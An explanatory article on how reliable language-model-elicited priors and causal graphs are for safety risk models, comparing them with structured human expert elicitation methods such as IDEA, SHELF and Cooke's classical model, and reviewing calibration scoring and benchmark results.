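# How reliable are priors and causal graphs elicited from language models for safety-relevant models?

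## Priors, causal graphs and the safety models that use them

Elicitation means using a set procedure to obtain a probability, a probability distribution or a causal graph from a human expert or a language model. Safety engineers and risk analysts have long elicited such judgements from experts because no data set supplies some of the numbers in their models. Researchers now ask the same questions of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which are trained on text that includes much of the published technical literature. The criteria for a good answer depend on the kind of risk model it will be used in.

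### Priors and posteriors

A prior is a probability distribution stating what someone believes about a quantity before using the data at hand. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the distribution that results once the data are in. Write θ for the unknown quantity and D for the data:

p(θ | D) ∝ π(θ) × p(D | θ)

Here π(θ) is the prior, p(D | θ) is the probability of seeing the data D if θ were the true value, and ∝ means "proportional to". The analyst multiplies π(θ) by p(D | θ) for every possible θ and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

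*LLM-Prior* (2025), which proposes generating priors with a language model, gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is unknown. Given a description of the coin as probably fair, the language model returned Beta(5, 5), a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 that peaks at 0.5. Updating a Beta distribution means adding the number of heads to the first parameter and the number of tails to the second. Eight heads in ten tosses give Beta(13, 7), which peaks at 0.667, between the prior's peak of 0.5 and the observed 0.8 share of heads. With a flat Beta(1, 1) prior, the peak would have been at 0.8.

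The sum of a Beta prior's two parameters is a rough measure of how much data the prior is equivalent to. *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to elicit priors from language models, uses this sum as the prior's "effective sample size", so Beta(5, 5) counts as ten observations.

In safety work the data are often a short run of tests without a failure, so the estimated probability of failure depends heavily on the prior. Suppose one analyst starts from Beta(1, 99) for a component's probability of failure, with a mean of 0.01, and another starts from Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 0.1. After 20 tests without a failure, their posterior means are 0.008 and 0.033, still a factor of four apart. After 1,000 such tests, both are close to 0.001.

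### Causal graphs and Bayesian networks

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. A Bayesian network combines such a graph with a table for each variable, which lists its probabilities given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Hanea, Hilton and colleagues (2022) worked with experts to build one for studying the spread of an oyster parasite in New Zealand, described in *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*. They call the graph the qualitative part of the network and the probabilities the quantitative part. Leaving out an arrow amounts to claiming that two variables are independent, sometimes only once the values of certain other variables are known.

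The tables grow quickly as a variable gains parents. A yes/no variable with two yes/no parents needs four probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' values, and with ten parents it needs 1,024. Hanea and colleagues warn that where data are scarce, needing so many probabilities can lead to informal and indefensible numbers. They chose a variant that needs one distribution per variable and one correlation per arrow, but still had to elicit information on more than 100 parameters.

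Standard Bayesian networks do not allow loops. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that these networks cannot directly represent feedback, which limits their use for systems whose parts keep reacting to one another.

### Fault trees and the two-sensor example

A fault tree starts from one undesired outcome, the top event, and works backwards to the combinations of faults that would produce it. The faults are joined by gates. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) stress that the tree covers only the faults its analyst considered realistic. They also describe it as a qualitative model first, to which an analyst may then add numbers.

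Take a protection system that shuts down a machine when the pressure gets too high. It has two sensors, and it fails only if both fail on demand, that is, at the moment the machine needs them. Each does so with probability 0.01. The fault tree has a single AND gate with two inputs. Drawn as a causal graph, the same system has three variables:

- sensor A fails
- sensor B fails
- the protection system fails

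An arrow runs from each sensor to the system. No arrow joins the sensors, and no other variable points to both of them. The system's table gives a probability of 1 when both sensors fail and 0 in the other three cases.

Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, gives the general rule for an AND gate:

Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B | A)

The last factor is the probability that B fails given that A has failed. If the sensors are independent, this is Pr(B), and the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 demands. The independence comes from the graph, and nobody measured it. If a shared cause, such as a common power supply, can disable both sensors, 0.0001 is too low.

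The same steps apply to larger trees. Jahanian analyzes a safety function with three sensors, a logic solver, a relay and two valves, and finds seven minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that cause the top event. The calculated probability that the function is unavailable is about 0.000045. Roughly 95% of it comes from one cut set, the simultaneous failure of the two identical valves. Jahanian calculates that cut set's probability by multiplying the valves' failure probabilities as if they failed independently.

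An analyst may have to elicit which variables belong in the model, which arrows join them, and what numbers to attach to them. In the two-sensor system, someone has to think of the power supply first, then decide whether it feeds both sensors, and then estimate its probability of failure. Mistakes at some of these stages are harder to correct than at others. Bench tests of single sensors can correct a wrong estimate of 0.01, but no number of them will reveal a power supply that nobody listed.

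### Why safety work relies on judgement

Some failures are too rare to measure practically by testing the whole system. An engineer would need about 30,000 consecutive demands without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a protection system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. Showing with the same confidence that one sensor fails no more than once in 100 demands takes about 300. Needing fewer tests is much of the appeal of analysing a system part by part, as the US nuclear regulator's Reactor Safety Study did on a large scale in 1975. The smaller number of tests is enough only if the structure used to combine the parts is right, and that structure is largely a matter of judgement.

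Other events are too new to have good data. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, reviewed the evidence available for modelling catastrophic misuse of AI and found every kind inadequate. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what an AI system can do, indicate whether a capability exists but not how likely anyone is to cause harm with it. Incident records suffer from selective reporting, and common databases of software vulnerabilities do not normally record what an AI system contributed. As attackers adopt AI tools, it also becomes harder to know how often they would have succeeded without them. Some events, such as reactor accidents and biological attacks, are too harmful to cause deliberately to collect data.

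Expert judgement fills the gap, but eliciting it takes time, money and an experienced facilitator. It is also open to bias, and Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle when they have no data to calibrate against. Asking a language model is far cheaper, which is a large part of its appeal here.

The resulting probabilities may be used in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British definition in Defence Standard 00-56, quoted in the Ministry of Defence guidance *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given environment. Jackson and colleagues see risk models as one source of evidence for such a case. The risk model supplies causal pathways and probabilities, which the safety case uses in an argument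 for or against deployment. A safety claim can therefore depend on an elicited probability, such as 0.01, that is several steps removed from it in the argument.

### Ways of asking a language model

The most direct way to elicit a prior from a language model is to ask for the parameters of a distribution. In *OpenEstimate*, a benchmark of numerical estimation, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had language models choose a normal, lognormal or Beta distribution, explain the choice and return the parameters in a fixed format. The answer can be used directly in Bayes' rule, but it can be badly wrong if the model enters a parameter on the wrong scale. The parameters of a lognormal are on a logarithmic scale, so a median of 30 dollars requires an entry of about 3.4. The prompt includes a warning that entering 30 would imply a median of ten trillion dollars.

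Selby and colleagues likewise asked for parameters, and their prompt gave the model an expert persona before the question. They required an answer such as "Beta(1, 1)" to prevent the model from giving general advice about elicitation or suggesting that they consult a real expert.

Asking for quantiles avoids the notation. A quantile is a value below which the unknown quantity lies with a stated probability. According to Hanea and colleagues, human experts usually give three, often the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile. *OpenEstimate* has an alternative prompt that elicits five. A three-quantile answer for one of the sensors might be 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, and the analyst would then fit a curve through those points. Anyone who knows the equipment can interpret such an answer immediately, which is harder with a pair of Beta parameters.

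In repeated sampling, the analyst asks the model the same question many times and treats the answers as a distribution. For survey questions with fixed answer choices, *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compares three procedures: asking one prompt five times, asking five paraphrases once each, and asking the model to state the distribution directly, then averaging over three requests.

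The meaning of the spread in repeated answers depends on how the prompt is worded. If the language model is asked for a best estimate every time, the spread mostly reflects randomness in how it generates text. Lowering the temperature, which controls this randomness, shrinks the spread without adding knowledge. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) instead prompts the language model for one plausible draw from its belief distribution and tells it not to give a collapsed average. This is closer to what a prior needs, but it assumes that a language model can draw at random from a distribution on request. Selby and colleagues cite earlier work by Hopkins, Renda and Carbin in which repeated sampling failed to produce reasonable distributions of random numbers.

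To elicit a graph, the analyst lists the variables, or has the language model list them, and then asks of each pair whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither. Ten variables make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. The answers can form a loop, in which A causes B, B causes C and C causes A, and the analyst then has to remove an arrow. Pairwise questions also don't separate direct causes from indirect ones. A language model may correctly say that the power supply affects the protection system, but the graph needs no arrow between them if the whole effect passes through the sensors. Requesting the entire graph in one answer makes such redundant arrows easier to avoid, but leaves no record of which pairs were considered.

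### A stable answer and a correct answer

However the analyst asks, people often confuse whether the reply reflects a stable belief of the language model, meaning only that its other answers and decisions fit with the reply, with whether the reply is right about the world. For example, a language model could give each sensor a failure probability of 0.01 under every wording of the question, and recommend maintenance accordingly, while sensors of that make fail one time in twenty.

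Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested how well language models' stated probabilities fit their decisions. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients, asked for the probability of a condition, and in a separate session asked for a diagnosis. If the stated probability captured all the information the model used, adding the diagnosis should not improve a prediction of the patient's true condition. It improved the prediction in all 16 combinations of model setting and medical task. Including the diagnosis cut prediction error by a modest 5 to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

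Later models do better on this count. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 differently framed questions about each case. For the best of them, one stated probability predicted the remaining answers over 90% as well as all the other answers combined. A single reply is still noisy. When Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about the same case several times, the path the reasoning happened to take typically accounted for about half of the variation in the final probability.

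Coherence, meaning that probabilities obey the rules of probability, also concerns only how a model's answers fit together. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) give the example of assigning probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Anyone who bought bets on both at those prices would pay 1.1 for a certain return of 1. They test for such violations within one chat and, more strictly, across separate chats. A language model that gives a sensor a 0.2 chance of failing and a 0.8 chance of working passes this test whatever the sensor's actual failure rate.

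In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight language models how likely travellers were to choose each of 300 US airports, repeating the request up to 20 times. Each model's top-ranked airports soon stopped changing, but the models disagreed with one another, even within a family. On a scale where zero means identical distributions, Llama models of different sizes differed by 0.36 to 0.50, while changing the prompt produced differences of 0.13 to 0.33. At most one of several incompatible distributions can match travellers' real choices, so a model's answers can be stable and still wrong.

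Judging whether elicited answers are correct requires an outside standard. Probabilities are well calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so about 10% of the events given a 10% probability should happen. The corresponding measure for intervals is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside them, which should be about 95% for 95% intervals. One 95% interval may miss the true value by bad luck, but ten misses in twenty are strong evidence of overconfidence. The analyst therefore has to use a set of questions whose answers the analyst already knows, as Cooke's method does when it scores human experts.

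## How accurate human experts are under structured elicitation

Most individual experts state their uncertainty badly, even in their own field. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 professional studies that tested experts on questions with known answers, and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Pooled answers from a panel are considerably better. A language model that replaces a panel therefore has to match the panel's pooled answers, which is harder than matching a typical member's.

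### Anchoring, overconfidence and group pressure

Anchoring means that a number already in someone's mind pulls their estimate towards it. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

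Experts can anchor on last year's figure, a colleague's estimate or their own first guess. For this reason, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, gave participants past data only where it was public and the question would have been unclear without it. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, a review of elicitation methods, report that experts in several data sets changed their initial judgements only when they heard good reasons to. This reluctance is a weakness if the first answer was careless, but it also protects against conformity.

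Anchoring is one suggested cause of overconfidence, meaning intervals that are too narrow. An expert who first gives 0.01 as the most likely failure probability may then set the bounds too close to it. In many elicitation procedures, experts therefore give the bounds before their best estimate.

Experiments do not clearly support asking for the range before the best estimate. Richard Block and David Harper reported in 1991 that people who wrote down a best estimate first gave less overconfident ranges, the opposite of what anchoring predicts. The evidence is better for letting experts choose their own level of confidence, which reduced overconfidence in an experiment cited by Hemming and colleagues. In the four-step format, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, then says how likely the interval is to contain the truth. The analyst then rescales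 all the intervals to a common level. For example, if an expert gives a range of 0.003 to 0.03 around a best estimate of 0.01, with 60% confidence, the analyst multiplies both distances from 0.01 by 80/60 and gets an 80% interval of about 0.0007 to 0.037.

Thinking about bounds may also improve the best estimate, because it makes the expert consider other ways things could turn out. Hanea, Hemming and Nane call this "a sensible but insufficiently tested intuition".

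Experts come under group pressure once they hear one another. They may defer to a senior or forceful colleague, or settle on an answer because agreeing is comfortable. The main elicitation protocols differ mostly in how they deal with this pressure.

### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Participants answer a questionnaire without meeting. A facilitator summarises the answers, usually as a median and a spread, sends the summary back without names and asks everyone to answer again. This repeats until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is complete. Anonymity removes the influence of rank, and the feedback gives people with unusual answers a reason to check them. But the feedback also gives everyone a new anchor, and a median alone doesn't explain why anyone should move towards it. A 1999 review by Gene Rowe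 and George Wright nevertheless found that Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of individuals' separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is designed to produce a distribution that the whole panel accepts. The experts receive training and a summary of the evidence. Each then privately writes down plausible limits, a median and quartiles, so that no one anchors on another expert's answer. The facilitator displays the resulting curves and leads a discussion. The experts then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them. Because they are describing this observer's view, experts can accept the group's result without giving up their own,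 but the facilitator still has to restrain dominant members while the group reaches agreement.

There is very little evidence on SHELF's accuracy. Hanea, Hemming and Nane know of only one study, from 2020, that checked its results against known answers. The study had three experts, and the group's judgement was better than any of their initial estimates. The experts give only a joint answer after the discussion, so it is also hard to tell whether the discussion improved anyone's individual judgement.

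IDEA keeps the discussion but drops the consensus. Its name lists its steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each participant studies the question and answers privately, often in the four-step format.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows the group its anonymised answers and asks people, especially those at the extremes, to explain their reasoning.
3. **Estimate.** Each participant privately gives a second and final answer.
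4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the final answers by a formula.

When participants give their second answer privately, they can accept an argument without publicly siding with the person who made it, or reject it without a confrontation.

Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA by email with 76 participants in eight randomly assigned groups. They asked about 14 future quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, 13 of which they could later check. One was the number of crown-of-thorns starfish that divers would count per two-minute survey tow at a particular reef. During the discussion, one participant changed their answer from 60 to 0.6. Another, who had placed the reef near the wrong town, lowered theirs to 4. The survey later found 0.14. Such misunderstandings have little to do with skill in probability, and discussion is a good way to catch them.

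Across the questions, group averages almost always outperformed individuals, and the second round improved both individual and group judgements. But every group held a discussion, so we can't tell from this study how much of the improvement came from discussion and how much from answering a second time.

Some common advice on running an expert panel is well supported. Groups of about five to twelve are large enough for a fairly stable average, according to the studies that Hanea, Hemming and Nane review, and neither credentials nor peer recommendations predict who will judge uncertainty well. Almost every protocol also includes training in probability, but nobody has rigorously measured how much it improves experts' judgements. Nobody has compared SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's classical model in an experiment large enough to rank them, either.

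### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model in the late 1980s. In this method, the analyst measures how well each expert judges uncertainty and weights that expert's answers accordingly. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the procedure in detail.

The analyst first writes seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. Unpublished monitoring data and official reports due out shortly are good sources. If no data exist on the exact subject, the questions can cover closely related ones. For the New Zealand oyster parasite, the analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Anyone who helps write the seed questions cannot serve on the panel. For the same reason, seed questions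 can score a language model only if their answers were not in its training data.

Each expert then answers the seed questions and the real questions alone, in the same format, usually by giving the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The experts do not see one another's answers or revise their own. This prevents group pressure, but it also makes it harder to notice when someone has misunderstood a question, for example by thinking of the wrong reef, so Hanea and Nane strongly recommend a trial run of the questions beforehand.

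Scoring reduces an overconfident expert's influence on the result but does not make the expert less overconfident. The method therefore depends on the assumption that performance on the seed questions predicts performance on the real ones.

### Statistical accuracy with ten seed questions

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to each question into four bins. If the expert's percentiles are right, the true value falls below the 5th percentile with probability 0.05, between the 5th and the median with probability 0.45, between the median and the 95th with probability 0.45, and above the 95th with probability 0.05. Call these probabilities p₁ to p₄. After M seed questions, let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of true values that actually fell in each bin. The distance between the two sets of shares is

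I(s, p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where an empty bin contributes zero. The expert's statistical accuracy is

SA = Pr(χ²₃ > 2M × I(s, p))

where χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. This is a p-value. It gives the approximate probability that an expert whose percentiles were all correct would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose there are ten seed questions and the true values fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 across the bins. Then

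I = 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) = 0.751

and 2M × I is 15.0, which gives a statistical accuracy of about 0.002. Six of the ten true values lie outside the expert's 90% intervals, where one would be expected. If the true values instead fall 1, 4, 5 and 0, I is 0.075, 2M × I is 1.50 and the statistical accuracy is about 0.68.

| True values in the four bins | Outside the 90% interval | Statistical accuracy |
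|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 1, 4, 5, 0 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.002 |

The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because ten true values cannot split exactly in the expected proportions. Differences near the top of the scale mean little. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts with identical 90% intervals, one scoring 0.83 and the other 0.39. The second expert scored lower only because four of their medians were exactly right, and the formula counts a true value equal to the median in the bin below it. Hanea and Nane advise reading the score as a rough pass or fail, with the threshold commonly set at 0.05. The chi-square distribution is also a poor approximation with only ten questions.

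### Information and weights

An expert could score well on statistical accuracy by giving enormous intervals with sensible medians, so Cooke added a score for how concentrated the answers are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. Let rₖ be the share of this range that bin k occupies. The information score for the question is

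Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

and the expert's overall information score is the average over all the questions. On a range from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. Percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1, so halving the interval roughly doubles the information.

The weight of an expert is proportional to

SA × information, if SA is at least α, and 0 otherwise.

The analyst usually chooses the cut-off α that gives the pooled distribution the best combined score on the seed questions. Statistical accuracy affects the product much more than information does, because it varies over several orders of magnitude, while information rarely varies by more than a factor of about ten. If the overconfident expert in the worked example has an information score of 2 and the other expert has a score of 1, their products are about 0.004 and 0.68, so the overconfident expert gets about half a per cent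 of the total weight even with no cut-off.

### Pooling distributions and averaging quantiles

In a linear pool, the analyst averages the experts' probabilities. If Fᵢ(x) is the probability that expert i gives to the quantity being at most x, the pooled probability is

F(x) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(x)

where the weights wᵢ add up to one. They are all the same under equal weighting, and come from the seed questions under performance weighting.

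Averaging the experts' percentiles is easier than using the linear pool, and many analysts do it without realising that the result is different. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. The linear pool gives each expert's distribution half the weight, so its 90% interval runs from close to 0 to close to 11.

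The averaged interval is too narrow because its width is the average of the experts' widths. Disagreement between the experts doesn't widen it, even though it is good evidence that the quantity is uncertain. In a linear pool, the variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so greater disagreement makes the pooled distribution wider.

How experts' judgments are combined makes a large difference in practice. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that equally weighted averages of percentiles had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 in 18 of the same 33 studies, while equally weighted linear pools did in only one. The IDEA study on the Great Barrier Reef averaged the bounds of participants' intervals, so its good results for group averages do not show that averaging bounds is safe in general.

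Averaging experts' medians also gives less accurate best estimates than taking the median of their pooled distributions. In one food-safety study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but the average of the experts' medians was 533. The medians of the equally weighted and performance-weighted linear pools were both close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that the average of medians had errors 1.46 times as large as those of the median of an equally weighted pool, and 1.65 times as large as those of the median of a performance-weighted one. Asking experts for full distributions is therefore useful even when the analyst wants only a single number.

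### The record of experts and panels

Cooke and colleagues assembled the largest recent collection of results, covering 49 studies carried out since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three quarters of the experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, whereas only about one in 20 should score that low if their percentiles were right. Hanea and Nane describe an earlier set of 322 experts with nearly the same failure rate, 73%.

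Experts on the same panel also differ widely in accuracy. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically several hundred thousand times the worst expert's. Some of that could be luck, since a panel faces only a dozen or so seed questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study. If the differences between experts were only noise, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in about two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the experts were interchangeable in perhaps a fifth of studies.

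Because the differences persist, weighting experts by past performance could work on new questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues set aside about a fifth of each study's seed questions, calculated weights from the rest, and scored the pooled distributions on the questions set aside. They repeated this for every possible split (45 in a study with ten seed questions). Performance weighting had a higher combined score (accuracy times information) than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of so many wins would be about one in five million.

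Performance weighting had the advantage because its distributions were more informative. Average statistical accuracy on the questions set aside was 0.43 under performance weighting and 0.54 under equal weighting, where a perfect assessor would average 0.5. In the 33 studies available earlier, Colson and Cooke found that performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative, with intervals about half as wide. Neither accuracy figure is strong evidence of good calibration, because each test used only two or three questions, which can reveal only gross errors. Equal weights are a reasonable choice for an analyst who worries mainly about intervals being too narrow.

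Performance weighting also often gives all the weight to the best expert. In studies where it did, its combined score was 2.0 times that of equal weighting, compared with 1.4 times in the other studies.

### Disputed tests of performance weighting

Cooke co-wrote most of the studies that validate his method, and other researchers have disputed it. *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) tested whether the method's advantage held on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in five.

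In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) took the 13 usable studies with at least 16 seed questions, split each study's questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke also argued that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, because it shifts weight towards experts who judged the removed question badly.

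Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, and their weights are proportional to how well they predicted the tosses. With all the tosses included, the weights are equal and the pool gives tails a probability of 0.5. When one tail is removed, the expert who favoured heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the pool gives the removed tail a probability of only 0.32. The reverse happens when a head is removed, so the pool predicts every removed toss badly.

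The argument is sound, and the tests that set aside a larger block of questions reduce the problem, but their results are averages across studies. In one of the 33 studies, on San Diego, performance weighting did worse than equal weighting no matter how many seed questions the researchers used to set the weights.

### Honest answers and proper scores

Clemen also asked whether experts have an incentive to report what they believe. A scoring rule is proper if experts maximize their expected score by stating their true beliefs. Cooke's score is proper only in the limit of many seed questions, and only with a cut-off above zero.

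With ten questions, an expert can raise their score by answering dishonestly. Suppose an expert's cautious intervals capture all ten true values, five on each side of the medians, for a score of 0.55. If the expert had deliberately given an absurdly high interval for one question, its true value would have fallen below the interval, leaving four captured values below the medians and five above, and the score would have been 0.68.

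Cooke's defence is that adding up proper scores question by question can reward the wrong expert. Cooke imagines two forecasters who each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using each of ten values from 5% to 95% equally often. At each value, it rains exactly as often as the first forecaster predicts. For the second, it never rains on days with a forecast below 50% and always rains on the rest. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong, yet that forecaster gets a better quadratic score, 0.835 against 0.665. The second forecaster is more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but a risk model multiplies the stated probabilities together, so the probabilities themselves must be accurate.

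*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) separates rewarding honesty from rewarding quality. It adapts the continuous ranked probability score, a well-known proper score, into a test of statistical accuracy. This test is more forgiving than Cooke's original because it is insensitive to estimates that are consistently too high or too low. That is a serious drawback in safety work, where analysts need to detect failure probabilities that are consistently too low. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) compares five measures on 6,864 expert estimates and finds that the measures behave differently, so a report of expert accuracy should always name the measure used.

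### Seed questions with a common cause

Cooke's formula treats the seed questions as independent, but often they are not. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, October 2026) examines a study of political violence with 21 seed questions, eight of which asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different regions. An unexpected worldwide surge that year would have pushed all eight true values into the experts' upper bins. An expert with well-calibrated beliefs about each region would then have looked badly calibrated because of one surprise.

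Calleo's correction replaces the number of seed questions with a smaller effective number:

M_eff = M / δ, and SA = Pr(χ²₃ > 2M_eff × I(s, p))

Here δ, the design effect, is 1 for independent questions and grows with the correlation between them. In the worked example, the expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 scored 0.002. With δ = 2, the ten questions count as five and the score rises to 0.057, just above the usual threshold. Software for the classical model already has a setting for this adjustment, but analysts had no principled way to choose its value. Calleo estimates the value from how similar the questions are in region, period and type of quantity, and proposes more exact versions of the correction.

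In simulations with ten strongly related seed questions, the standard score rejected up to 14% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. With 100 such questions, it rejected up to 68%. Adding related questions makes the problem worse because each is counted as new evidence but adds little. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them provides at most as much evidence as about 15 independent questions.

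Calleo estimated the effect of dependence between seed questions in three real studies, where 21, 18 and 20 questions carried about as much information as 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. In the panel on political violence, all 15 experts scored below 0.001 by the standard formula, and only one came close to 0.05 after correction for dependence. Across 45 older and newer published studies, 75% of experts fail at the 0.05 level by the standard formula, and 53% would still fail if every study had a design effect of 2. Dependence may therefore exaggerate how badly experts perform, but it is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

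In Calleo's simulations, pooled forecasts weighted by the corrected scores performed about as well as those using the standard weights, or slightly worse, because the standard score's excessive penalties fell mostly on experts who really were miscalibrated. The correction matters more for judging individual experts than for weighting their forecasts.

It also cannot distinguish a shared tendency to guess too low from a surprise that shifts all the true values upwards, because all the experts are estimating the same set of values. Better statistics cannot separate the two without outside data, such as earlier years' values of the same quantities.

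## Elicited priors scored against real data

Seed questions work only if the expert has not seen the answers, and a language model may have seen almost any published figure. Researchers therefore look for ways to score elicited priors against quantities they can check but that are unlikely to have been published. They have computed new statistics from old surveys, asked about events that happened after a model's training ended, and used private medical records.

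Studies also differ in what they score. Some compare the prior with the true value. Others use the prior in a statistical model, fit the model to data and measure how well it predicts. A poor prior can still look good when only the fitted model's predictions are scored, because the data partly correct for it.

### Averages of random subgroups

Renda and colleagues generated 178 benchmark questions from three data sets: 43 about jobs listed on the recruitment site Glassdoor, 61 about company finance from the database Pitchbook, and 74 about health from NHANES, a US national survey. Most ask for the average of a randomly chosen subgroup, such as the mean weight of adults over 40 who have diabetes and high cholesterol and take medication for depression. The researchers required each added condition to shift the average by at least 5%, so a model could not do well by repeating the national figure.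 Someone who knows how weight varies with age and diabetes could still make a good estimate.

For each question, the researchers drew five records at random from the subgroup and combined them with an almost flat prior to get a baseline estimate, which they compared with the mean of the language model's prior. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B. Most models' average errors were about as large as those of the five-record baseline, and some were significantly larger.

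The results for o4-mini show how much this varies by subject. The table's third column gives the share of questions on which the prior alone was closer to the truth than the sample. The last column shows how often the elicited prior led to a better posterior than the flat prior when the researchers updated both with the same sample.

| Data set | Records in sample | Elicited prior better than sample | Posterior from elicited prior better |
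|---|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor | 5 | 37.0% | 71.4% |
| Glassdoor | 30 | 8.7% | 70.5% |
| Pitchbook | 5 | 50.8% | 69.6% |
| Pitchbook | 30 | 50.8% | 81.6% |
| NHANES | 5 | 74.3% | 70.4% |
| NHANES | 30 | 37.8% | 50.4% |

The prior alone did best on the health questions, but a sample of 30 records was enough to remove its advantage. On the company finance questions, it beat the sample half the time, regardless of sample size. A few very large funding rounds probably make the average of even 30 companies unreliable, which would also explain why adding the prior to the data helped most on these questions. On the Glassdoor questions, the prior lost to the sample most of the time but still improved the posterior in about 70% of cases.

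Win rates don't measure the size of the misses. The priors often beat the sample, but their average error was no smaller, so some of their misses must have been large. Results were similar on the continuous ranked probability score, which evaluates the whole distribution. Relative to the score from five records, o4-mini's was about equal on Pitchbook (a ratio of 1.01, where lower is better), somewhat worse on NHANES (1.17) and much worse on Glassdoor (2.42).

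The models' stated uncertainty was also unreliable. If the priors were well calibrated, a quarter of the true values would fall below the first quartile. For every model, more than a quarter did, meaning that the models tended to guess too high. On Pitchbook, too many true values also fell above the third quartile. Even the best models' priors were too narrow there, since capturing 80% of the true values took three standard deviations around the mean, compared with about 1.3 for a normal distribution. On Glassdoor the priors were, if anything, too wide. Wider priors went with larger errors on the health questions but not consistently on the others, so an analyst could not use width to decide which answers to trust.

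Renda and colleagues found that changing the elicitation method had no consequential effect on accuracy or calibration with GPT-4o and o4-mini. They compared asking for parameters, for five quantiles, and for a mean and standard deviation. They also varied the system prompt and the temperature or reasoning effort.

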